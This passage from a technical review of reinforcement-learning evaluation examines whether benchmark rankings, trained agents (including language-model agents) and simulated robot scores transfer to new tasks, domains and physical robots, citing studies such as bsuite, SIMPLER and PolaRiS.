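Omi and colleagues also tried to predict how the ten algorithms would rank on unfamiliar tasks, which is harder. They removed every dataset from one family of environments, trained a statistical model on the others, and used it to predict the rankings on the missing family. The model used properties that a practitioner could look up, such as the source of the recordings and episode length.

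| | Overall ranking from the other families | Model that uses the task's properties |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau with the true order | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Best algorithm among the three recommended | 47% | 63% |
| Score lost by using the best of the three | 0.09 | 0.03 |

A tau of 0.32 means that the overall ranking put 66% of pairs in the right order, and the model raised this to 70%. Neither is close to Atari-5's accuracy, even though all the datasets came from one collection. The last row is more encouraging for an engineer who can try three algorithms. The overall ranking often missed the best one, but the average loss was small, and knowing something about the task reduced it further.

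### Tests of one ability

Some suites don't try to identify the best algorithm. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) introduced bsuite in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* as a set of small experiments that each target a specific ability, such as memory or exploration. They compare it to the unit tests programmers use to check one part of a program, and say it is not "a leaderboard to climb".

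The memory test shows the agent a signal, either +1 or −1, at the first step, and the agent has to repeat it at the last step. The experiment varies the number of steps from 1 to 100. DQN, which has no memory, learned nothing when episodes lasted longer than one step. An agent with a recurrent network, which can carry information forward, did well up to 30 steps and was essentially guessing beyond that. The designers could confirm this limit in the code, because the agent's training procedure looked back exactly 30 steps.

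The exploration test, called deep sea, starts the agent in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid. At each step, the agent drops one row and chooses to go left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an agent that goes right every time gets a reward of 1. An agent that moves at random has a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of finding the reward in an episode, which is about 1 in 1,000 for N = 10 and 1 in a quadrillion for N = 50. The small penalties make the reward even harder to find by teaching the agent to go left. Of the three algorithms tested, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, succeeded on large grids.

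Osband and colleagues give a practical reason to use such tests. Suppose a team adds a new exploration method to an agent for a very hard game, and its score doesn't improve. The method might not work, or something other than exploration might have been limiting the agent. Running the agent on deep sea helps to distinguish these cases, and no single bsuite environment takes more than 30 minutes to run.

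Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, take isolation further by creating the correct answer first. A randomly generated neural network defines the best action in every state, and the agent's reward depends on how close it comes. If d is the average distance between the agent's action and the best one, with every component of an action between 0 and 1, the basic reward is

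r = max(0, 4(0.25 − d))

In the default version, the environment gives this reward at every step. With d = 0.1, the agent gets 4 × 0.15, or 0.6. An agent that always chooses the middle of every range has an average d of 0.25, so it gets little reward. Because a perfect agent gets 1 per step, the researchers can calculate how far any agent falls short, which nobody can do for Hopper.

Researchers can also compare algorithms by changing one property of a task at a time. In tests with ten seeds each, PPO performed best when rewards arrived at long intervals, but its performance fell more than the others' when the environment withheld small rewards. SAC was the most robust to large numbers of state and action variables. TD3, a relative of SAC, did very well on simple tasks, but its performance fell fastest as the number of variables grew. Differences like these could explain why rankings change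 between suites that vary in several ways.

The tasks achieve this control by leaving a lot out. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their environments have no sudden changes in dynamics or severe bottlenecks. Dynamics often change suddenly when a robot's foot hits the ground, and Hopper's contact sensor was one of the things the MBPO repair couldn't handle. The agent also never has to give up reward now to earn more later, because the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one overall.

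The case for both suites rests on their design. An agent that solves deep sea must be able to explore in at least one demanding sense, and Pleiss and colleagues ran their experiments to confirm that familiar algorithms behave as expected, not to make new discoveries. Neither argument shows that results on these suites predict scores elsewhere. One reason to doubt that they do is that three exploration methods failed to improve on plain PPO in Craftax.

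The MBPO repair is better evidence that a narrow investigation can be useful elsewhere. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found the faults by studying one humanoid task closely, and their changes worked on four other tasks where MBPO had failed. They carried over an explanation of why the algorithm failed and tested it on new tasks. A similar check for deep sea would be to run a dozen algorithms on it and on Atari's hard exploration games, then calculate tau between the two rankings. Atari-5 predicts those games badly, so a test that predicted them well with little compute would be valuable.

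## Whether trained agents carry skills to other domains

Policy transfer is a harder test than ranking transfer because the agent gets no further training in the new domain. For a long time, nobody could test it between unrelated domains because an agent built for one would not run in another.

### Making an agent fit a new domain

An agent trained on Procgen cannot be tested directly on Gym's Hopper because the two use different inputs and outputs. The Procgen agent's network takes in a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and has 15 outputs, one for each action. Hopper supplies a short list of joint angles and speeds and expects three numbers, which set the force of each motor. A programmer could replace the network's first and last layers, but the new layers would start from random weights and need training on Hopper, so the test would no longer measure the original policy.

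Two environments can have inputs and actions of the same size but with different meanings. All 16 Procgen games share one image size and one set of actions, so a policy trained on CoinRun will run in Maze. But the up button makes the character jump in CoinRun and walk up a corridor in Maze, and the agent has to learn the difference through practice. Much smaller changes caused the Atari agents in the HackAtari experiments to fail.

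Language models made it practical to test trained agents in new domains, because they can act in any environment described in text, and their instructions can explain the commands. Another approach is to give the agent a screen, keyboard and mouse, which work in nearly any computer game. In both cases the agent can act in the new domain, so a poor score is evidence about whether its skills transfer.

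### One language model in four text environments

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* contains one of the clearest tests of this kind. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, for 150 steps in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) or Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They then tested it in the other three. The scores are success rates averaged over three seeds and the last four saved versions of the model, which avoids inflating the scores by picking the best version.

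The off-the-shelf model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, and a success rate near zero can't fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. They then trained it further in one environment at a time (success rates in %):

| Trained in | Tested in ALFWorld | Tested in WebShop | Tested in Sokoban |
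|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 |

Training in ALFWorld raised the score there by 47.2 points, while success in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. Of the six scores outside the training environment, four fell and two, both in Sokoban, rose slightly.

Reinforcement learning alone achieved nothing in SciWorld, so the second starting model was trained to imitate recorded examples, a method called supervised training. The examples were expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop.

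| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All 12 scores away from home are below the starting model's, by between 1.9 and 8.0 points.

The first starting model's fall to 15.2% in WebShop shows it forgetting a shopping skill it had picked up only 20 training steps earlier, and 15.2% is still well above the off-the-shelf model's score. The fall in ALFWorld after WebShop training, from 25.8% to 10.8%, is better evidence of damage to older skills, because the off-the-shelf model already had some success there.

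Two tables in the paper also give different WebShop success rates for the model trained in ALFWorld. The main table, cited above, gives 15.2% for the first starting model and 30.5% for the second, while a later table gives 10.8% and 17.8%. Success fell according to both tables, so the decline seems real, but its size is uncertain.

### Which training environments did the least damage

For each test environment, the researchers ranked the models that had trained in other environments, then added up each model's ranks. A low total means the model's training did relatively little harm to its other skills. They compared these totals with two properties of the training environment. One is how much text the agent has to read at each step, which they call state information richness. The other is planning complexity, which they measured by average episode length, counting every failure as the maximum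 50 steps.

| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per episode | Total of ranks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two environments with the best totals are fairly high on both properties, while WebShop has short episodes and ALFWorld has short observations. But this pattern comes from only four environments. Ranking them by either property alone puts four of the six pairs in the right order (Kendall's tau of 0.33), and a random ordering would do at least that well 9 times in 24. The researchers describe the evidence as indicative rather than conclusive.

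Their claim that realism isn't what matters is better supported. Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld simulates a household, yet Sokoban training did less harm to the model's performance in the laboratory. Its success rate there fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after Sokoban training and to 10.0% after ALFWorld training.

ALFWorld training produced the largest gain in its own environment, so models might simply forget more when they learn more. To test this, the researchers doubled the length of Sokoban training. The first starting model's gain in Sokoban rose from 36.0 to 67.9 points, but its success rates elsewhere barely changed, falling from 20.5% to 19.2% in ALFWorld and rising from 15.0% to 15.8% in WebShop.

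### Adding distractions

The researchers changed the observations directly to test whether richer observations cause better transfer, since a correlation across four environments can't show this. In half of the training episodes, they added text unrelated to the goal. For example, a household might contain a monitor showing a random page from the online shop. The task, the commands and the reward stayed the same. The method resembles data augmentation for images.

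These are the success rates (in %) for the first starting model:

| Trained in | Tested in | Starting model | Normal training | With distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.0 | 24.8 |

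Adding distractions during training recovered about half of what normal training had lost in three of the six cases. It did almost nothing in a fourth case and slightly lowered both scores in Sokoban. Gains in the training domain were as large as with normal training or larger. Adding distractions is therefore an easy precaution when the agent's eventual domain is unknown, but it mostly reduces losses in other domains. With the second starting model, only one of nine scores rose above its starting level (ALFWorld after WebShop training, at 25.8%).

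The paper's summary percentages for these six cases are too high. It reports improvements of 33%, 36% and 43% for the three training environments, but the success rates in its table give improvements of 20%, 22% and 30%.

In some cases, written reasoning mattered more than distractions. The model trained in ALFWorld without writing out its reasoning before each action succeeded there 77.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% when trained with reasoning. In WebShop, however, its success rate was 0.8% without reasoning and 15.2% with it. Choosing by the ALFWorld score alone would therefore have favored the version that did far worse in WebShop. The model trained in WebShop, by contrast, did better in Sokoban without reasoning, at 17.8% against 12.8%.

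Supervised training before reinforcement learning limited later losses in the environments it covered but left the model more prone to losses in Sokoban, which it did not cover. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, WebShop success fell by 19.4 points in the first starting model but by only 4.3 points in the second, which had imitated WebShop episodes. Neither model had imitated Sokoban episodes. After reinforcement learning on WebShop, Sokoban success stayed level in the first model and fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the second.

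### A second matrix, with mostly gains

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar experiment and found that training in one environment usually helped a little in others. They used two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 and five environments. Besides WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, these were SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine, and TextCraft, a text version of crafting in Minecraft. These are the scores of the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged over eight attempts at each task:

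| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

When agents were tested in environments they had not been trained on, 15 of the 20 scores rose. The average change across all 20 was 3.4 points, compared with 41.5 points in the agents' own training environments. About three fifths of the total gain in new environments came from tests in BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. Without the BabyAI tests, the average gain in new environments is 1.7 points.

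Transfer within an environment was far stronger. When the same model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

In Xi and colleagues' study, training in ALFWorld raised WebShop scores from 28.6 to 34.3, whereas in the first experiment of *Paying Less Generalization Tax* it more than halved them. The starting models may explain part of the difference. Xi and colleagues began with an off-the-shelf model that had no recent WebShop training to forget, while the model in the other experiment had 20 steps of it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Xi and colleagues also trained models in two environments in turn, and those models mostly kept their recent skills. One that had learned WebShop and then trained in TextCraft went from 86.5 to 86.3 in WebShop. However, it had trained in WebShop until its performance levelled off, and a half-learned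 skill may be easier to lose. The two studies also used different language models. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

The individual results suggest that agents carry over habits more than general ability. Training on SearchQA raised a model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. Xi and colleagues found from the episodes that the original model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. That habit is useful wherever there is a search box, but it doesn't help with the household tasks in ALFWorld, where the same model's score fell by almost ten points.

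Training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent had come to depend on BabyAI's lists of available actions and struggled to choose valid ones without them. However, the same training raised the score of the smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters, from 15.3 to 28.4, so the environment alone can't explain both results.

When the eventual domains are known in advance, an agent can simply be trained in all of them. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mixture of them, although skills in ALFWorld and SearchQA declined somewhat during the sequence. Order mattered more for environments outside the training set. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than one trained in the opposite order.

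### From games to exam questions

Two studies from 2025 report much larger gains on exam questions after training on simple games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, which uses a three-card deck. The same model plays both sides, so its opponent improves at the same rate. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

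Some roles are easier than others, as going first is in tic-tac-toe. The training algorithm therefore keeps a running average b of past results for each role in each game, and learns from the difference between the latest result R and that average:

A = R − b

If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the model gets less credit for winning from the easier side. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its exam scores fell.

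Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model:

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
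| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the other two, which had already had further training, gained 2.0 and 1.4. Part of the large gains may come from learning to work through a problem and give an answer in the required form, which ordinary instruction training also teaches. The game results are consistent with this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, fewer than a random player (24.5%). Across six games, the self-play model won 59.5% on average, but the standard instruction-trained model won 57.6% without any self-play.

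Training against random moves made the model collapse, and training against a fixed language model helped less than self-play. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for patterns of reasoning in the transcripts. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, while it calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This fits the idea that some habits carry over, though working case by case is common in mathematics anyway.

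Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, used a model that reads images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It practised Snake, in which two snakes compete for apples on a grid, and a puzzle about how far an object has been rotated. They then tested it on image-based questions. Their controls are useful for separating possible causes. These are the results for Snake alone:

| Training | Mathematics | Block scenes | Geometry | Average |
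|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 | 49.1 |
| Snake, with random answers marked as correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 49.4 |
| Imitating answers from Snake | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on Snake | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 | 62.3 |

In the second row, the model improved only when the rewards were accurate, so practice in producing answers wasn't enough. The third row shows that training the model to imitate the same game data made it worse at mathematics and geometry.

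However, 70% of the total gain came from questions about block scenes, which combine arithmetic with pictures of three-dimensional shapes. Mathematics scores rose by only 1.7 points. The prompts for Snake also contained mathematical hints, such as advice to find the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Without the hints, the average was 59.5.

Xie and colleagues report that their model, after practising both games, beat MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry, but this comparison also needs scrutiny. On one of the two geometry tests, MM-Eureka scored 3.8, while the original model scored 45.6. A drop that large probably has more to do with not giving answers in the expected form than with poor geometry. On the other test, MM-Eureka was slightly ahead, at 53.1 against 51.0.

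The trained model also played seven Atari games it had not practised, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. But the total is in raw points, and 700 of the 998 points gained came from Ms. Pac-Man. Scores rose in five games, stayed the same in Pong and fell from 9 to 0 in Breakout.

### New games with familiar controls

The Atari test used short text commands, whereas *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays three-dimensional games as a person does. It sees the screen and sends key presses and mouse movements, with no access to the game's internal state. The team trained the agent, a version of Gemini, mostly on recordings of human play, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check. The training set had seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments.

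In its training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players. The tests started from saved positions that were not in the training data, but the maps, menus and items were familiar.

To test transfer, the team kept two games out of training. One is ASKA, a Viking survival game released only in June 2024, which left less time for text about it to enter Gemini's training data. The other is Minecraft, where the test uses 50 MineDojo tasks, each in 15 different worlds. Knowledge from Gemini's training data could help the agent there, as it can in the BALROG games. Using both games helps to separate skill with the controls from prior knowledge. The people in the human comparison had played other video games but neither of these.

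The SIMA Team reports that the agent could carry out non-trivial tasks in new games and even in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. Transfer to a new game is harder than transfer to a new level, because the visuals, menus and rules all change. It is still easier than transfer to a new domain, because the skills can overlap. ASKA, one of the new games, involves gathering resources, crafting, building and fighting, all of which the agent had practised elsewhere.

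The results also can't be credited to reinforcement learning in particular, because SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its underlying model, training data and ability to reason in words, as well as its training method. The matrices for text environments isolate the effect of reinforcement learning much better, since they compare the same model before and after it.

### Testing different kinds of agent on the same tasks

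A matrix covers one model at a time. Comparing an agent trained on a task with one that has only read about similar tasks requires running both on the same episodes. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) describes a suite of 37 grid tasks for this comparison, each with four difficulty levels. The suite provides the same state as an image, a grid of text symbols, a description in words or two kinds of structured data, so a small network and a language model can play the same level.

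The suite rescales returns in the same way as Atari scores, except that 1 means the agent matched a hand-written program that solves the task, not a human. These are the leading agents of each type:

| Agent | Experience with the tasks | Overall score | Where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, after supervised training | 250,000 examples from the solving programs | 0.447 | Navigation, planning, reasoning, memory |
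| GPT-5 mini | None | 0.309 | Generalisation |
| PPO | 2 million steps on each task and difficulty | 0.287 | Working with or against other agents |

The PPO row covers 148 separate policies. Berseth trained one for each combination of task and difficulty, and each played only the combination it had trained on. The PPO score therefore measures how well PPO learns these tasks and gives no evidence of policy transfer. The supervised model is a single policy for all the tasks, but it was trained on examples of each, so its score shows that it can handle new levels of familiar tasks. Only GPT-5 mini was new to the tasks, so its lead in the generalisation category is the most relevant result for transfer, though that category has just three tasks.

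Asking the language models to reason briefly before each move raised their scores by a factor of three to ten, and they did better with grids of symbols than with descriptions in words. They saw only the current observation, not earlier ones, so their scores on the memory tasks reflect the set-up at least as much as the model. GPT-5 mini was a small model even when it was new, and stronger models may well change the ranking.

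*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) takes the same approach to physical reasoning. Its agents control a simulated robot arm to stack blocks into a target shape. A small network moves the arm directly by outputting five numbers per step, while a language model can give commands such as "pick up this block" and "place it there".

One target is a T, with two blocks side by side on top of a third. If each block is one unit wide, the centres of the upper blocks are 0.5 units from the middle, directly above the edges of the lower block, so they are on the point of falling. Turning the lower block by 45 degrees keeps them up because two of its corners are then 0.71 units from the middle. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash solved most of the easy tasks with the text commands but failed most of the hard ones. Ghugare and colleagues ran each model only once per task because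 of the cost, and newer models have since appeared.

ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 suite by Chollet and colleagues, is also open to both kinds of agent. It has 135 turn-based grid environments, and only some are public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. Berseth's main criticism is that it gives a single overall score. In Agentick, a single score would have hidden that the best agent overall was not the best at generalisation or at dealing with other agents.

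## Whether simulated scores predict performance on physical robots

Nearly every score so far comes from software. Trials on a physical robot are slow, because somebody has to watch the machine, reset the scene after each attempt and repair whatever breaks. Simulated scores can replace some of those trials only if they predict the results. The direct test is to score the same policies both in simulation and on the robot.

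### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, compared simulated and real performance in indoor navigation. They used a distributed version of PPO to train nine agents for 500 million steps each in Habitat, a simulator that can load scans of real buildings. The agents differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings during training. The researchers then set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room and loaded a scan of each into Habitat. Each agent drove five routes through each arrangement, repeating every route three times on a robot and three times in simulation. The 405 robot runs took about 40 hours, and the same number of simulated runs took less than a minute.

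At first, the simulator had much the same settings as a public competition held in 2019. Nearly all the agents succeeded on almost every simulated route, but their success on the robot varied widely. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.18, where 1 means a perfect rising linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.60 for SPL, a score that gives less credit for roundabout routes. In 9 of the 36 pairs of agents, the agent with the higher SPL in simulation had the lower SPL on the robot.

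Much of the problem came from collisions. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall, but Habitat let the simulated robot slide along the surface, as many video games do to make movement smooth for human players. The agents learned to use this sliding to take shorter paths. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so a slide around an obstacle could count as a shortcut through it.

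Kadian and colleagues then tested the simulator with sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the combination with the highest correlation. With no sliding and no movement error, the correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same real runs. The benefit of removing sliding is still credible, since the agents were plainly exploiting it. The benefit of removing movement error is harder to explain, because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of movement error didn't match the real robot, in which case including it made the simulator a worse predictor than leaving it out.

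The new settings mattered less for picking the best agent, because the same agent, which used a depth camera, had the highest SPL under the old settings, under the new ones and on the robot. But the old settings understated its lead. Under them it scored 0.81 and two agents tied for second at 0.80, while on the robot it scored 0.74 and those two scored 0.61 and 0.58.

### Two measures of agreement

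For policies with real scores Rᵢ and simulated scores Sᵢ, whose averages are R̄ and S̄, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √( Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² )

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their scores on the physical robot. MMRV averages each policy's largest violation, counting zero for policies with none, so a lower value is better.

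| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Here the simulator wrongly ranks B above A but correctly ranks C last. The numerator of r is 0.0067 and the denominator is 0.0467, so r is about 0.14. The MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13. If A's real score were 0.61, the simulator's ranking would still be wrong, but the error would hardly matter, and the MMRV would fall to 0.007. Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order, would be 0.33 in both cases.

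Both measures would be perfect even if every simulated score were exactly half the real one.

The correlation is also unreliable when there are few policies. If the simulated and real scores were unrelated and both normally distributed, r would still exceed 0.9 by chance about 14% of the time with three policies, 5% with four and 2% with five. Most of the studies below have three to nine policies.

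### Policies that learned from real robots

Most of the later evidence concerns robot arms whose policies learned by imitating demonstrations recorded on real machines. These policies are tested in a simulator but never trained in one, so they can't have learned to exploit its flaws, as the navigation agents did. However, the simulated images are unfamiliar to them, a change of appearance like those in the visual suites. Such policies often score lower in simulation than on the robot, whereas an agent trained in the simulator is more likely to score higher in simulation. The results below are therefore evidence about testing robots in simulation, and only indirectly about reinforcement learning.

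Li and colleagues built a suite called SIMPLER for two robot arms. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated arm and copied real colours and textures onto the arm and the objects. They also adjusted the simulated motors until commands recorded from the real arm moved the simulated one along the same path. They tested six policies on a Google robot and three on the cheaper WidowX arm, with four tasks for each robot and about 1,500 episodes in total. On the Google robot's three main tasks (picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers), r averaged 0.92 and the MMRV averaged 0.056.

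The results for opening drawers show how a simulator can get the order right and the scores wrong:

| Policy | Success on the robot | Success in SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 81.5% | 60.1% |
| RT-1, after 15% of training | 70.4% | 46.3% |
| RT-1-X | 51.9% | 29.6% |
| RT-2-X | 33.3% | 15.7% |
| Octo-Base | 14.8% | 0.9% |
| RT-1, at the start of training | 0% | 0% |

The policies rank in the same order in simulation as on physical robots, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98, but every working policy's success rate is 14 to 24 percentage points lower in simulation. A buyer who needed 75% success would have rejected the fully trained RT-1 based on its simulated score.

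The policy in the last row also raises the correlation. Operators stopped testing it on drawers after two trials because it might have damaged the robot, so it could be rejected without a simulator. In the can task, r is 0.976 across all six policies but only 0.62 among the four best, which succeeded in 76% to 92% of real trials. The policy that did best on the robot came third in simulation. With 75 real trials per policy, the top three were too close to separate reliably, so this mismatch may not be due to the simulator. But the high overall correlation mostly reflects how easy it is to tell good policies from bad ones.

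A correlation between simulated and real success rates can mean almost nothing when it is based on only three policies. On a WidowX block-stacking task, r was 1.000, but only one of the three policies stacked the blocks on the real robot, in 3 of its 24 trials. Any simulator in which only that policy succeeded would have produced the same correlation, whatever the policy's simulated success rate.

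Li and colleagues also used simulation to predict a result before testing it on the real robot, which is more convincing evidence. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and RT-1-X was less so. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29% to 0%, while RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%.

A common alternative to simulation is to measure how closely a policy's actions match those in recorded demonstrations. This did much worse, with an average r of 0.31 on the same three tasks. *AutoEval* (2025), which introduces a system for running real-robot trials with very little human help, reports that this measure correlated negatively with real performance. SIMPLER did better, but its accuracy depended on the policy, and an average correlation doesn't show which policies it will misjudge. One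 policy, Open-π₀, performed very poorly at moving a toy eggplant to a sink in SIMPLER but usually succeeded on the real robot.

### Scanned scenes, and LIBERO as a predictor

SIMPLER's photographic backgrounds work only with a fixed camera, but many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead turns a short video of a room into a three-dimensional copy made of small coloured discs, which software can draw from any angle. A physics engine simulates movement and contact. Building a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

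Researchers made simulated copies of six real scenes, each with one task, such as stacking blocks or putting tape in a container. They tested four kinds of general-purpose policy, in five configurations, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy in each scene. Scores included partial credit for steps such as lifting the right object. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across scenes and was 0.81 in the worst one.

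These results depended on extra training, without which the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Before the simulated tests, Jain and colleagues briefly trained every policy on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated demonstrations. The roughly 350 simulated demonstrations came from 15 other scenes, so the policies didn't practise the test tasks.

To find out why, the researchers ran trials that were half real and half simulated. Performance didn't drop when a policy was given real images and the simulator determined how the arm moved, but it fell by about 25% across three tasks when the policy was given simulated images and the real arm moved. The main problem for this policy was therefore how the simulation looked. The tasks all involved rigid objects, though, and the simulator's physics would probably matter more for folding cloth.

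Jain and colleagues also tested LIBERO, a simulated suite that many papers on robot policies use to compare their methods. They trained each policy on the suite's largest set of tasks for 50,000 steps and ran 4,500 episodes per policy, which took about ten times as much computing as their own method. Nearly all the policies succeeded in 90% to 95% of LIBERO episodes, but their performance on the real robots ranged from poor to good.

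LIBERO scores predicted real performance badly. Nearly every policy scored above 90%, so the remaining differences were small and chance could easily outweigh them, a problem that also affected success rates in the first navigation test. LIBERO also tested the policies on tasks they had been trained on. A LIBERO score of 95% shows that a policy can learn LIBERO's tasks, but it is little help in choosing a policy for a real kitchen.

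*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival system that also builds scenes from video. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, its average r was 0.911 and its MMRV was 0.018. When PolaRiS was tested without the extra training, its correlation was more than 0.59 lower, or about 0.32 at most. Jain and colleagues recommend that training, so this isn't a fair test of PolaRiS at its best. But the result matters to anyone who wants to score an unmodified policy, since even brief training changes the policy.

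### A simulator made of video

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that generates video. The policy chooses a movement, the network generates what the robot's three cameras would show next, and the policy reacts to those images. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, then grades each run from 0 to 5. The scale gives partial credit because the video sometimes goes wrong even when the policy has made no mistake.

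They used this to replay RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials of policies on real robot arms. Each generated run started from the camera images at the start of a real trial and lasted 30 seconds. Eight policies produced 4,186 runs, which took about 100 hours of GPU time. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard and a rank (Spearman) correlation of 0.970. Scores from PolaRiS also correlate closely with this leaderboard (r = 0.98).

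The correlation held up reasonably well when Jeon and colleagues changed the scoring. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, r was 0.944. When the judge recorded only success or failure, r was 0.901 with GPT-4o and 0.876 with Gemini.

Individual runs are much less trustworthy. The generated video tends to break down when the robot touches something, and objects may dissolve or change shape. In a check of about 100 runs, GPT-4o's grades were about one point higher than people's on average, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. With around 500 runs per policy, errors that affect all policies equally have little effect on the ranking, but errors that favour one kind of policy would not average out over any number of runs.

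Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the researchers suggest that the method could test policies before deployment in such places. But nobody tested the robots in a real mine tunnel, and the leaderboard reflects performance in ordinary surroundings, so the correlation shows only that new scenery hardly changed the ranking. That might be because the same policies are best everywhere, or because the generated tunnel lacks whatever makes a real one difficult.

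### The same simulators on other tasks

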